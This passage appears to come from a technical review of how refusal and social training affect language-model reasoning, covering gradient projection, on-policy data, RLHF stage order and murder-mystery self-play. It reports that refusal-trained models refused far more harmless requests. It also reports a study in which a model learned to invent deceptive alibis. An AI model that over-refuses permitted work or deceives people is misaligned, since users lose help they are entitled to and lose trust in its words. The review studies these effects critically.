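To remove the tax, they look for the vector closest to the safety gradient that does not oppose the reasoning gradient:

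$$\min_{\tilde g_s}\,|\tilde g_s-g_s|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde g_s\cdot g_r\ge 0.$$

The solution is the PCGrad projection, applied only to the safety gradient.

When the conflict is severe, projection removes much of the safety gradient and the model learns refusal slowly. Sun and colleagues therefore choose which reasoning problems to protect. They score each candidate problem $i$ by $\max(0, -g_s\cdot v_i)$, where $g_s$ is the safety gradient and $v_i$ is the problem's gradient, and keep only the problems with the lowest scores. They compute each score from a single derivative of the problem's loss along the safety gradient, so they don't need to store a gradient for each problem.

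This selection weakens the protection where it matters most. Suppose the reasoning gradient $(3,1)$ is the average of $(0,2)$ for an algebra problem and $(6,0)$ for a geometry problem. The safety gradient $(-1,2)$ agrees with the algebra gradient and conflicts with the geometry gradient. If the method uses both problems, the combined step lowers the algebra loss by 0.06 and the geometry loss by 0.14. If it keeps only the algebra problem, it has no conflict to remove, and the step raises the geometry loss by 0.06. The measured tax would then be zero even though the model got worse at geometry.

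The main experiments used DeepSeek reasoning models of three sizes. The table gives average scores before and after training. The general tests cover mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Model size | Safety | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

(The paper prints 65.8 for the largest model's original safety score, but the individual results average 60.8.)

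These averages show little or no tax, but the seven-billion-parameter model solved 56 of 166 problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, down from 66. The drop could be chance with so few problems, but it does not support the claim that the method eliminates the tax. Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model in any of these experiments. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, and they report no mathematics or programming scores for it.

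The projection contributed little. Without it, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 on MATH500 instead of 93.1 and solved two fewer programming problems. Without any reasoning data in the mixture, the model also scored 90.6 on MATH500, about two points below the original model, whereas Huang and colleagues' model lost 43 points on the same test after DirectRefusal. The projection therefore had little loss to remove in mathematics, and it left most of the loss in programming.

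Refusal training did more harm elsewhere, by making the model refuse harmless requests. Across three tests of excessive refusal, the original model refused an average of 5% of harmless requests, and the trained model refused 48%. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced that rate to 22%. None of the general tests would reveal this change in refusals.

### Protecting a capability subspace

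The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, called OGPSA, does not need reasoning problems in every batch. It computes one gradient from 200 examples of helpful replies and another from 200 examples of truthful answers. It scales the helpfulness gradient to length one, which gives a direction $u_1$. Then it subtracts from the truthfulness gradient whatever lies along $u_1$ and scales the remainder to get $u_2$. These two directions define a plane in a space with billions of dimensions, and this plane is the "low-rank" subspace that stands in for the model's general capabilities. Each safety update removes everything in that plane:

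$$\tilde g_s=g_s-(g_s\cdot u_1)\,u_1-(g_s\cdot u_2)\,u_2.$$

OGPSA removes these components even when they would have improved the protected abilities, so it prevents positive transfer as well as interference. SAVeR² removes only the conflicting part.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 refusals, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both in succession. The table gives results for Qwen. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and IFEval tests instruction following.

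| Test | Original | SFT | SFT + OGPSA | DPO | DPO + OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 | 31.3 | 34.5 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 72.8 |

After SFT, the projection recovered most of the lost instruction following but reduced safety slightly. With DPO, it also improved safety by 9 points, which is hard to explain because the method discards part of the safety gradient. On Llama with DPO, it instead reduced safety, lowering the StrongReject score from 97.7 to 85.9 while raising IFEval from 41 to 64.

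The headline result is that, when SFT and DPO were applied one after the other, the projection raised the "average gain" over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This figure averages the percentage change on each of ten tests, so a test with very low scores can dominate it. Qwen's SimpleQA score rose from 0.5 to 3.0 with the projection, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement in its average gain. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement.

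The evidence on mathematics is thin. After SFT, Qwen scored 90.8 on GSM8K with the projection and 89.6 without it. On AIME 2024, it scored 9.2 with the projection and 8.8 without it. The paper gives no scores for the original model on these tests, so it is unclear whether refusal training had damaged its mathematics at all. When the researchers built the subspace from 200 GSM8K problems instead, the AIME score rose to 11.0. Choosing reference examples close to the ability one wants to keep makes sense, but a gain of about two points on such a hard test is weak evidence for it.

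OGPSA also took less time than mixing in general data. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and just over 4 hours with 10,000 general examples added. However, the comparison covered only one mixing proportion, so, as with the older gradient-surgery studies, a better-tuned mixture might have closed some of the gap.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total tax after $T$ steps:

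$$\text{tax}\;\le\;\frac{L}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t^2\,\big|\tilde g_s^t+\beta g_r^t\big|^2,$$

where $L$ is the largest curvature along the path. The bound contains no first-order term because the projection has removed any conflict. But nobody knows $L$ for a large language model, so the bound does not say whether the tax is a tenth of a point or thirty points. It also grows with every step, although a falling learning rate slows its growth.

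The proof uses the true reasoning gradient, but in practice the method estimates it from the current batch of problems. A step can be harmless for those problems and still hurt performance on others, as in the geometry example. OGPSA similarly protects only what its reference examples measure. Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.9 when the reference examples covered only helpfulness, and 3.4 when they also included truthful answers.

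The optimiser can also undo the projection. The proof assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. Adam's first step moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient. The safety gradient $(-1,2)$ and its projected version $(-0.7,2.1)$ have the same signs, so they produce the same first step. With a learning rate of 0.01, that step raises the reasoning loss by 0.02. Later steps can differ between the two versions, but the rescaled step may still not be at right angles to the reasoning gradient. Projecting the optimiser's final step would avoid the problem, but SAVeR² and OGPSA both describe projecting the gradient.

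Curvature can defeat the projection even with plain gradient steps. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analysed the reverse case, in which training on a harmless task weakens a model's safety. Their argument about the path of training applies to any ability that depends on a few sensitive directions. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task at the start, then after a short training time $t$ the parameters have moved by

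$$-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3).$$

Here $\nabla g$ describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The first term can be at right angles to every sensitive direction even when the second is not. The path then starts out safe but bends along at least one sensitive direction.

For example, let the safety loss be $y+xy$ and the reasoning loss $20x^2$. At the starting point $(0,0)$, the safety gradient is $(0,1)$, so a small step changes only $y$ and doesn't affect the reasoning loss. But as $y$ falls, the gradient acquires an $x$ component. After training for a short time $t$, $x$ has grown to about $t^2/2$ and the reasoning loss to about $5t^4$. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the reasoning loss by about sixteen, which could look like a sudden collapse after a period with little visible harm.

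Springer and colleagues conclude that such drift is inevitable unless the projection is updated as the geometry changes. Their theorem assumes that the bending term points into the sensitive directions, but they could not measure this term in real models because doing so required too much computation. OGPSA provides some indirect support. With a subspace computed only once, Qwen scored 1.5 on SimpleQA after DPO, no better than without projection. Refreshing the subspace every five steps raised the score to 3.4. A developer who uses projection should therefore recompute the protected directions throughout training.

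### Refusals in someone else's words

Xie and colleagues instead blame a mismatch between the training data and the model's own writing, since another model usually wrote the refusals. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words before training. The researchers keep the original text if the model writes more than 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of following them, and then fine-tune as usual.

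The experiment used s1.1-7B and three refusal datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Before refusal training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. The table shows both figures after training.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, reworded | Safety, original text | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
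| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewording the DirectRefusal text recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. On the 32-billion-parameter model, reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original text and to 60.1% with the reworded text. That model's safety score was 93.9% with the reworded text and 97.0% with the original, so some of the recovery may have come from weaker refusal training.

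They also varied how many of 600 DirectRefusal examples were reworded. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with none reworded to 66.4% with all reworded. In another series, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of original examples to 600. The 29.0% and 16.4% both seem to come from training on 600 original examples, so differences of ten points between single runs may not mean much. The rise from 29.0% to 66.4% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

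The supporting correlation is much weaker evidence. Xie and colleagues measured distribution shift by comparing each trained model's answers on MATH500 with the original model's. A model that has stopped reasoning, or that refuses to do the problem, will produce very different text and also get the answer wrong. Distribution shift and lost accuracy would therefore rise together whatever had caused the damage.

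Besides matching the data to the model, rewording replaces DirectRefusal's six-word thought with the model's own reasoning, which is probably longer. Rewording STAR-1, which already contained careful reasoning about each request, gained only 3.4 points. Most of the benefit could therefore come from no longer teaching the model to skip its reasoning. Training on such short reasoning is also a kind of mismatch, but a developer could fix it with longer examples from any source.

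The loss also depends on which model is trained. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, training on STAR-1 lowered a 7B DeepSeek model's MATH500 score by only 2.4 points, whereas s1.1-7B lost 27 points in Xie's. The two groups used different test settings, and Xie's limit of 5,000 tokens per answer may have cut off some long solutions. Huang and colleagues had already guessed that familiar data does less harm, because SafeChain, which came from a DeepSeek model, hardly affected the DeepSeek model in their study.

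Refusal may need very little training. After training on only ten examples from STAR-1, s1.1-7B gave safe answers to 98% of harmful prompts, and ten examples from either of the other datasets brought the rate to nearly 90%. Evidently, the model could already refuse before this training. But the models trained on ten examples answered only 30% to 52% of the harmless XSTest requests, and Xie and colleagues do not report how well these models reasoned.

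### Why training on a model's own text forgets less

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on replies it wrote itself, which researchers call on-policy data. Such data avoids the mismatch that Xie and colleagues describe. If that mismatch causes much of the safety tax, reinforcement learning should harm reasoning less than imitation does.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation and reinforcement learning on mathematics, not refusal. Two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base were trained on about 47,000 problems. One imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other learned by reinforcement learning from whether its own answers were right. Average mathematics accuracy rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with imitation and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on four tests of conversation, instruction following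 and everyday knowledge fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with imitation but rose to 53.2% with reinforcement learning.

Some of the loss from imitation was probably due to format. On HaluEval, which normally requires a yes-or-no answer, the imitating model scored 2%, far worse than guessing. It also carried habits from math into other tasks. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, it produced a stream of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" before writing one.

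They also measured KL divergence, the average difference between two models' log-probabilities for the same text. On instruction-following prompts, a version trained to imitate shorter solutions diverged from the original model by 0.283, while the version trained with reinforcement learning diverged by 0.019. The two versions differ in both the algorithm and the source of the training text, so this comparison can't establish which of them protects the model.

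*Retaining by Doing* (2025) tried to separate the effect of on-policy data from that of the algorithm's other features, and found that the data was responsible for the reduced forgetting. Models also forgot much less under supervised fine-tuning when they rewrote their training examples at the start of each pass. *RL's Razor* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing two on-policy and two off-policy methods on science questions. One method in each pair learned from bad answers. The on-policy methods learned the task with less forgetting and a smaller KL divergence from the original model, whether or not they used bad answers. The divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot.

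A rough calculation shows why the source of the text matters so much. Suppose a model already refuses a harmful request 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make it refuse every time by favouring those replies, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of $\log 10\approx 2.3$. If the model must instead learn one particular refusal that originally had a probability of one in a million, the divergence is $\log 10^6\approx 13.8$. Both trained models refuse equally often, but the second has changed much more.

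This fits the small loss in mathematics performance in Sun and colleagues' experiments, since they trained mostly by reinforcement learning. However, their model is a partial exception to the rule about divergence. It differed strongly from the original on harmful prompts but very little on general ones, perhaps because they mixed reasoning problems into the training. Interference can still occur with on-policy training, since the mathematics losses that Ding and colleagues found all came from reinforcement learning.

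### Telling conflict from mismatch

Mismatch and gradient conflict can both occur in the same run. A model's loss is high on unfamiliar text, so the gradient tends to be long. Mismatched refusals could therefore harm reasoning because $g_s$ is long, even if its direction conflicts only slightly with the reasoning gradient. Researchers could test this by measuring $g_s$ for the same refusals before and after rewording them in the model's own words. If rewording shortens $g_s$ but leaves its cosine with the reasoning gradient unchanged, the mismatch was acting through the gradient's length. If a clearly negative cosine moves to zero, the wording caused the conflict. If the cosine stays negative, refusal itself probably conflicts with reasoning.

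An experiment on behaviour would need a control like the neutral replies in the warmth studies. Researchers could train separate copies of a model on refusals in its own words, refusals in another model's words, and ordinary answers to harmless questions from each of the same two sources, with similar amounts of reasoning in all four sets. If mismatch causes the loss, the other model's ordinary answers should reduce reasoning accuracy about as much as its refusals do, and refusals in the model's own words should barely reduce it. If refusal conflicts with reasoning, both sets of refusals should harm reasoning more than the ordinary answers do, and projection should help even when the wording is the model's own. Researchers could collect s1.1-7B's own refusals instead of producing them by rewriting, since it already gave safe answers to between 28% and 49% of harmful prompts, depending on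 the test.

The closest existing result favours mismatch. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on reworded refusals with a memory-saving form of LoRA, its safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7% and its reasoning score from 57.8% to 59.2%. The matching run with the original wording cannot serve as a control because it scored exactly the same as the untrained model on all three safety tests, which suggests it learned nothing.

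## When does social training improve reasoning?

Xie and colleagues found a slight gain in reasoning after refusal training, though it could be due to chance. Three other studies report larger gains after training on ordinary chat prompts, murder-mystery games and invented dialogues about arithmetic.

Social training could make a model's output tidier, so that it wastes fewer of its limited tokens. It could also lead the model to try more varied solutions during reinforcement learning and so find correct ones sooner. Or it could teach operations that social and mathematical problems share, such as asking a question, checking an answer and considering another view. Training a model to be generally helpful, which is a disposition, can make its output tidier, while questioning and checking are skills. Variety is neither a disposition nor a skill, since a developer can increase it just by changing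 how the model samples its tokens.

### Helpfulness training before mathematics

The largest gain comes from *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which NVIDIA researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and then trained them in five stages of reinforcement learning: RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. They write in one place that the RLHF prompts included no mathematics or code, and in another that they removed mathematics and competitive programming, so some ordinary programming questions may have remained.

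The table shows results for the 8B model that always reasons before it answers. In ArenaHard, a judge model compares chat replies. IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether replies obey strict instructions such as a word limit.

| Test | After SFT | After RLHF | After instruction stage | After mathematics stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
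| GPQA | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| IFBench | 23.2 | 23.9 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 41.4 |

RLHF raised the programming score by 10.6 points, far more than the 2.9 points gained in the later programming stage. The gain was similar in an 8B model that can also answer without thinking (10.5 points) and in the 14B model (9.2 points). The mathematics gain varied more, from 3.5 points in the first model to 2.2 in the second and 0.7 in the 14B model.

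The trained disposition was general helpfulness. A 72-billion-parameter reward model learned it from 82,000 pairs of replies. Annotators had rated some of the replies for correctness and verbosity as well as helpfulness, so the reward probably favoured correct, concise replies. The results therefore provide little evidence about warmth.

The training that produced this improvement also weakened strict instruction following, lowering the IFEval score by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues explain that the qualities people prefer in a reply can conflict with rigid constraints, and that the RLHF prompts resembled IFEval's. For example, a reward model may give a high score to a good 320-word summary even though it exceeds a 300-word limit. The score on IFBench, which uses other constraints, hardly changed, so the model had not become worse at following every kind of instruction.

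The next stage repaired the damage with a combined reward. A reply that broke an instruction got nothing, and one that obeyed got

$$1 + \sigma(\hat R),$$

where $\hat R$ is the reward model's score relative to the other replies in the group. Rewarding obedience alone had lowered the chat scores in early experiments, because a badly written summary could still earn full marks for its length.

### Finishing the answer or reasoning better?

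Wang and colleagues credit the gains to less repetition and verbosity, which lets the model finish more answers within the 64,000-token limit. Their training set-up encouraged this. It capped replies at 12,000 tokens, and the reward model scored only the final answer, not the thinking before it. If the model never finished thinking, the reward model received the unfinished text and usually gave it a low score. Rambling therefore lowered the model's reward even on simple chat questions.

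If unfinished answers count as wrong, accuracy is

$$a = c\,q,$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that the model finishes and $q$ is its accuracy on those. Suppose RLHF left $q$ unchanged and raised $c$ to 1. The AIME gain would then require that about 5% of answers had been unfinished before RLHF, since 71.6/75.1 is roughly 0.95. The programming gain would require 16%.

Five percent of the mathematics answers could easily have run out of tokens. Wang and colleagues report that small and medium-sized models left 15% to 20% of AIME answers unfinished just after fine-tuning, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and doubling the limit might not be enough to finish all of them. It is less likely that 16% of the programming answers ran out. Unfinished answers also tend to be on hard problems, which the model would often get wrong even with room to finish, so more than 16% would have to run out to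 explain the programming gain. Better use of the token budget could therefore explain the whole mathematics gain but probably not the whole programming gain.

RLHF helped on easy, medium and hard programming problems alike, which could have more than one explanation. Easy problems should rarely need 64,000 tokens, so the gains on them suggest better reasoning or better code. But a model caught in a loop will run out of tokens even on an easy problem, so the gains could also come from less repetition, which RLHF supposedly reduced.

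Shortening the reasoning did not by itself improve accuracy. In the 8B model with both modes, the instruction-following stage shortened the reasoning on programming problems by another 20%, and accuracy fell by half a point. Mathematics training then lengthened the reasoning, and accuracy on medium problems rose. Cutting repetition seems to help until the model finishes most of its answers, after which harder problems seem to benefit from more thinking.

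In smaller experiments, the effect of the RLHF stage on reasoning depended on the prompts and the reward model. When Wang and colleagues kept mathematics prompts in this stage, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2 points, probably because a model of human preferences judges proofs and calculations less reliably than a programmed check does. In a separate test on an older 7B model, training with a 72B reward model led to an AIME 2025 score about 3 points higher than training with a 7B one, while programming scores differed by less than a point. The smaller reward model also tended to make the policy's answers longer. The 3-point difference is nearly as large as the AIME gain in the main experiment, so a weaker reward model might have eliminated that gain.

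In the other experiment, on the model with two modes, RLHF worked best when half the prompts in each batch required thinking and half did not, even though all the reported tests allowed thinking. If shorter thinking were the only benefit, training only on prompts that required thinking should have worked at least as well. Something in the replies themselves, perhaps clearer organisation, seems to have carried over, as it may have with Li and colleagues' conscientious personas.

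### The effect of stage order

Wang and colleagues first trained on mathematics and programming before RLHF, then reversed the order. They report that a model that has had RLHF starts mathematics training with a higher score and needs far fewer steps. Placing instruction-following training between the two made little difference, but placing it before RLHF gave much worse results.

They describe these comparisons without scores, so it is hard to tell whether RLHF raised the final level in mathematics or only reduced the training needed to reach it. They applied the same mathematics recipe to five different 8B checkpoints, and all of them reached about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps, which suggests the latter.

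When the social stage came first, the model also kept most of the benefit from that stage. Its ArenaHard score ended four points below its peak, and most of that loss came in the instruction-following stage. The score fell 2.3 points in the mathematics stage, but the last two stages regained most of those points. This fits the gradient-surgery experiments, in which Qwen2.5 7B kept most of its chat ability when mathematics came second. Wang and colleagues expect little forgetting in general, since the training is on-policy and the rewards for chat, mathematics and code overlap. But they warn that sharply conflicting rewards could still cause forgetting, for example if one stage rewards concise replies and another rewards detailed steps.

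Another reading of the result is that the social content of RLHF hardly matters. Instruction-following training raised accuracy on AIME 2024 considerably in *To Mix or To Merge*, where it was the model's first reinforcement learning after imitation. It lowered accuracy slightly, from 86.4% to 85.6%, in the NVIDIA pipeline, where it came after RLHF. Perhaps any first stage of reinforcement learning corrects habits left by imitation, and RLHF seemed to help because it came first. This is only a guess, since the two models also differed greatly in initial skill, but it would take few resources to test.

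### Faster learning and a higher ceiling

The second route, more varied exploration, should mainly affect how fast a model learns. GRPO needs both successes and failures on a prompt to learn from it. With eight attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, it gets both with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

If $p$ is 1%, about 8% of such prompts are useful. If a wider range of attempts raises $p$ to 5%, about 34% are useful. The model then learns much faster from the same problems, but the formula doesn't imply that it will eventually solve more of them.

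*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of this difference. The test used Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, wrote dialogues in which two, three or four characters with different personalities solve a puzzle by questioning and correcting each other until they agree. It also wrote ordinary single-voice solutions to the same problems. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 3B on 500 dialogues and another on single-voice solutions, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three on Countdown for 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the right format.

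After 40 steps, the dialogue model solved about 38% of the puzzles and the single-voice model 28%. The model with no fine-tuning learned more slowly but eventually caught up at about 58%, so fine-tuning on dialogues sped up learning without raising final accuracy.

A simple learning curve shows how a large early gap can mean very little later. Let accuracy after $t$ steps be

$$A(t) = A_{\max}\,(1 - e^{-kt}),$$

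where $A_{\max}$ is the ceiling and $k$ the speed of learning. Take two models with the same ceiling of 60% and speeds of 0.025 and 0.016. After 40 steps they score 38% and 28%, as in the experiment. After 250 steps both are within about a point of 60%. To show a higher ceiling, a researcher has to train both models until their curves are flat and find that a gap remains.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B look more impressive, with the dialogue model reaching 40% accuracy after 150 steps and the single-voice model 18%. Kim and colleagues write in the text that dialogue training led to higher final accuracy, but in the caption to their learning curves they write that the two models eventually converge. If the caption is right, the 22-point gap was also temporary. Faster learning is still useful to a developer with a fixed budget.

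Models fine-tuned on the Countdown dialogues also learned to spot fabricated political headlines faster than a model that had not been fine-tuned first. The benefit could therefore come from any extra practice at step-by-step reasoning.

Training on dialogues may be only one way to add variety and help a model explore. The modular gradient surgery experiments linked chat training to higher entropy, but Wang and colleagues improved programming scores by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A temperature of 1.0 gave better results than 0.6, although it also made training less stable.

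### Questions, checks and disagreement

Kim and colleagues argue that, beyond exploration, good reasoning resembles a discussion among several people, and that models can learn to reason this way through reinforcement learning without being taught to. When they rewarded the unmodified Qwen model only for accuracy and format, it began to ask and answer its own questions and to contradict itself more often. After 120 training steps, it was writing "we" and considering alternatives when an approach failed.

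They also compared existing models on 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was 35 percentage points more likely than its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3 to pose and answer questions repeatedly, after they adjusted for text length. A judge model identified several "voices" in the reasoning and rated their personalities. The voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning differed more in agreeableness than those in DeepSeek-V3's. In one chemistry solution, a sceptical voice with low agreeableness repeatedly re-examined the other voices' assumptions.

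If these findings are right, they support training models to disagree with themselves as they reason. A model that accepts its own first answer as readily as a sycophantic model accepts a user's would lose the benefit. Training for warmth and agreeableness has a quite different aim.

Some of the reasoning labeled as social may be ordinary self-checking. The judge counted "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but a single person checking a calculation might say the same thing. The study had separate categories for verification and backtracking, which overlap with the conversational ones. A correlation between conversation and accuracy could therefore largely reflect the known benefit of checking one's work.

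The steering experiment provides causal evidence. Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation and added it to the activations of an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model checked its results about six more times per puzzle. Subtracting the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

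This feature was exceptional. Random conversational features beat random non-conversational ones by only 4.2 points. In the paper's statistical model, checking, backtracking and similar strategies accounted for about 22% of the effect of steering on accuracy, and the rest is unexplained. Some of it could come from longer solutions, since the doubling of accuracy is a raw comparison that doesn't adjust for length, and a model steered to say "Oh!" more often may also write more.

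### Murder mysteries and mathematics

If social and mathematical problems share operations, practice at a social game should directly improve performance in mathematics. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *MARO* that it does. (A different Cai and colleagues ran the gradient-surgery experiments.) In *MARO*, Qwen2.5 7B played murder mysteries in which each character receives a backstory, questions the others and searches for clues. The characters then vote, and the innocent players win if they identify the murderer. Otherwise, the murderer wins.

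In the simple setting, players received the whole script at once and the story took place in a realistic world. In the complex setting, the script arrived in parts, the world was fictional and the mystery had one fixed solution. The researchers ran 100 games in each.

Individual moves are hard to judge in such games because the result comes only at the end. MARO gives every move the player made the game's final result, so even a pointless question counts as a good move if the player wins. Over many games these errors should partly cancel. To stop the larger side from dominating, the method uses equal numbers of winners and losers. If four innocent players beat one murderer, it keeps the murderer and one of the four, chosen at random.

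For a move $o$ in situation $s$, the method compares the trained model $\pi$ with the original:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(o\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid s)}.$$

Training should raise $\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ for moves from won games and $\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$ for moves from lost ones, where $z_0$ is a reference level. Winning moves then become more likely and losing moves less so. (The paper calls these terms a loss to minimise, which would have the opposite effect, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

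After training on the complex games, the model's scores when asked to reason step by step rose from 37.4% to 42.6% on MATH-500 and from 55.4% to 59.4% on GSM8K. Instruction following improved by one to three points, and MMLU scores rose only slightly. The simple games helped less with mathematics. Cai and colleagues conclude that models learn more general strategies from richer social situations.

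But the complex games also supplied about 50% more training moves (4,192 compared with 2,790), and a larger share of those moves came from losing players. Either difference could explain the better transfer. The gain on MATH-500 is 26 problems out of 500, which is only suggestive for a single training run.

The starting scores in the MARO experiments are surprisingly low. Shi and colleagues measured Qwen2.5 7B at 87% on GSM8K, more than 30 points above the MARO baseline. The model in those experiments must have failed many problems it could solve, perhaps because it broke the required format or stopped too early. A model that followed instructions slightly better could recover four of those points without getting better at arithmetic. The improved instruction-following scores are consistent with this explanation.

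More seriously, the training did not reliably make the model better at solving mysteries. When the trained model played the innocent characters against an untrained murderer, it won 26% of simple games and 43% of complex ones, compared with 41% and 58% for the untrained model. Cai and colleagues attribute the falling win rate of innocent players to more skilful murderers, but that cannot explain a lower win rate against an untrained murderer. When the trained model played the murderer against untrained opponents, its win rate rose from 42% to 53% in complex games and stayed at 59% in simple ones.

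A judge model nevertheless rated the trained players higher for communication and reasoning. The model seems to have learned to sound more like a capable detective without identifying more murderers. Better deduction is therefore unlikely to explain the mathematics gain, and more fluent, longer or better-organised writing is at least as likely an explanation.

The model playing the murderer learned a social skill in this report's sense, but not a kind disposition. Cai and colleagues write that training overcame the model's bias towards honesty and taught it to invent alibis. They note that such abilities could be used to manipulate people outside the game. Even if the transfer to mathematics is real, it gives developers no reason to expect the same from training a model to be warm.

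### How far a social skill transfers

*MARO* tests transfer between very different tasks, from mysteries to algebra. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) show in *Social-R1* that transfer is uneven even between social tests. They trained Qwen3 4B and 8B on 700 difficult questions about what characters believe, want or feel. They rewarded the models for answering correctly, for noting the relevant cues and then interpreting them, for keeping these steps consistent with the story, and for reasoning that was neither too long nor repetitive.

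The 8B model's average over eight social tests rose from 58.8% to 72.7%. Its score on SimpleToM, which asks what characters know and how they will act on it, rose from 62% to 97%. Its score on SocialIQA, an established test of social common sense, rose by less than half a point. The evaluation covers only social reasoning, so it neither supports nor contradicts a benefit for mathematics or programming. But a large benefit for mathematics would be surprising, given how little the training improved the SocialIQA score.

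In the study, the 8B model's thinking became about 250% longer without the reward for concise reasoning, and its score on Hi-ToM, a test of beliefs about other people's beliefs, fell from 71% to 63%. So longer output does not raise accuracy on every task. Wu and colleagues also found that a model rewarded only for final answers often chose the correct answer after faulty intermediate reasoning. Higher scores on a social test are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned an operation it could use on other tasks.

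### Ruling out extra training and longer output

The NVIDIA result lacks a control model that goes through the same first stage of reinforcement learning without the human-preference reward. This model would get the same prompts, number of steps and 12,000-token limit, but would earn reward only for finishing without repeating itself. If its programming score also rose by ten points, learning to finish without repetition would explain the whole gain. Testing both models at several token limits would also show whether a gap between their scores comes from unfinished answers, since that gap would close as the limit rises. Any gap that remained on problems both models finish must have another cause.

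MARO has a partial control for extra training, since two other methods used the same games and transferred less. A stronger control would assign wins and losses to the games at random, so that the model trained on equally long transcripts for as many steps but had no information about which moves worked. Training on a single-player detective puzzle with the same number of clues and decisions would then show whether the other players matter.

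Kim and colleagues matched the problems and final answers in their two fine-tuning sets, so easier material can't explain the faster learning from dialogue. But they did not match the reasoning. In their sample dialogue, one character notices that an attempt gives 20 when the target is 32, and another starts again. The sample monologue reaches the right answer on its first attempt and verifies it once. A fair single-voice version would contain the same mistakes, corrections and checks in about as many words. If dialogue still led to faster learning, the use of several voices would itself be helping.

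## Why can perplexity and benchmark averages miss the damage?

When Wang and colleagues trained their 8B model with RLHF, its average over six tests of reasoning, chat and instruction following rose by about 2.5 points, even though its score on one of them, IFEval, fell by 20.8 points. A developer looking only at the average would have missed that drop. Perplexity, the other common check after fine-tuning, is an average over tokens, so gains on some tokens can hide losses on others.

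### How errors cancel in perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

This equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens, so lower is better.

Suppose a model gives each token of a correct two-token answer a probability of 0.5. Its perplexity on the answer is $1/\sqrt{0.25} = 2$. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3125. Their product is still 0.25, so the perplexity is still 2. But another token can now be more likely than the correct second token, with a probability of up to 0.6875, which was impossible when the second token had a probability of 0.5. If that token is the last digit of a sum and the model always writes the most likely token, the sum may now be wrong.

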